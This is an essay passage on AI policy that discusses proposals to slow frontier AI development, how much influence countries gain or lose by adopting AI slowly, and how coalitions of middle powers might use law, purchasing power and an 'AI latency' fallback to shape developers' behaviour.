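A country that uses AI slowly does not slow the developers down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Companies would first give independent evaluators access like that of employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a complete pause but called for laws that include speed limits. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

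A country's share of influence falls when it alone adopts AI slowly, but not when developers slow down. Suppose Japan supplies 2% of the ratings that developers use. If only Japan halves its use, its share falls to about 1% and heavier users gain the rest. If developers take twice as long over each model while people use AI as much as before, Japan's share stays at 2%. Slower development also means that a country that waits two years misses fewer models. It misses two if a new generation comes out every year, compared with four if one comes out every six months.

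However, slower frontier development would keep each model in use for longer, along with any precedents it carries. Heavy users would keep forming habits and signing contracts during that time. If only some developers slowed down, the others could also take the lead, which is why Amodei wants coordination and continued American export controls on China.

Amodei argues that developers could slow down together without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead. He also says society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slower progress would leave more time for public debate. But if the American lead stayed the same, middle powers would have more time to speak without any new way to make developers listen. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the public should let the industry regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when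 Amodei proposed to slow it.

### Cautious countries acting together

Cautious countries can together recover some of the influence each would lack alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI by itself, but that together they can keep a real choice of technology. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier cyber crises. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate, and calls for Britain to help organise them.

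Acting as a group increases countries' influence much more through purchasing than through feedback. Anthropic could quickly replace the 3.3% of its revenue that one large foreign customer might supply, but ten such customers would supply a third, and it could not ignore losing that. If ten countries that each supplied 2% of the ratings all halved their use, their combined share would fall from 20% to about 11%, well short of the quarter they needed in the earlier example to change the preferred answer. A cautious group should therefore rely on law and purchasing power.

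The group also needs a fallback, or its members will be too dependent to carry out a threat. Ward-Jackson and McBride call this fallback "AI latency", by analogy with countries such as Japan that could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but haven't. European countries would learn to adapt open models, share computing power and practise switching suppliers, so they could build a good enough replacement in a crisis. They think a purely adoption-first strategy would leave Europe with nothing to use if its access were cut.

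The proposal would start with a coalition of willing countries instead of waiting for all of Europe. Each member would need a serious laboratory, company or public body of its own, since otherwise the coalition would have nothing to coordinate. Members would also have to agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions. That may be the hardest part, because a member that depends on the United States for its defence has a strong reason to say that the crisis hasn't started yet.

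Governments have begun to act together, at least in public statements. In September 2026, three months after the US government cut foreigners off from Fable, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The cutoff may have been the sort of shock Leicht did not expect. The Dutch use AI more than Americans do, so countries don't have to adopt AI slowly to take part in such joint action.

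A larger group of countries has more to bargain with, but its members agree on less. India and Pakistan could both support a test of whether a model helps people hack power stations, but they could not jointly tell a developer what the model should say about Kashmir.
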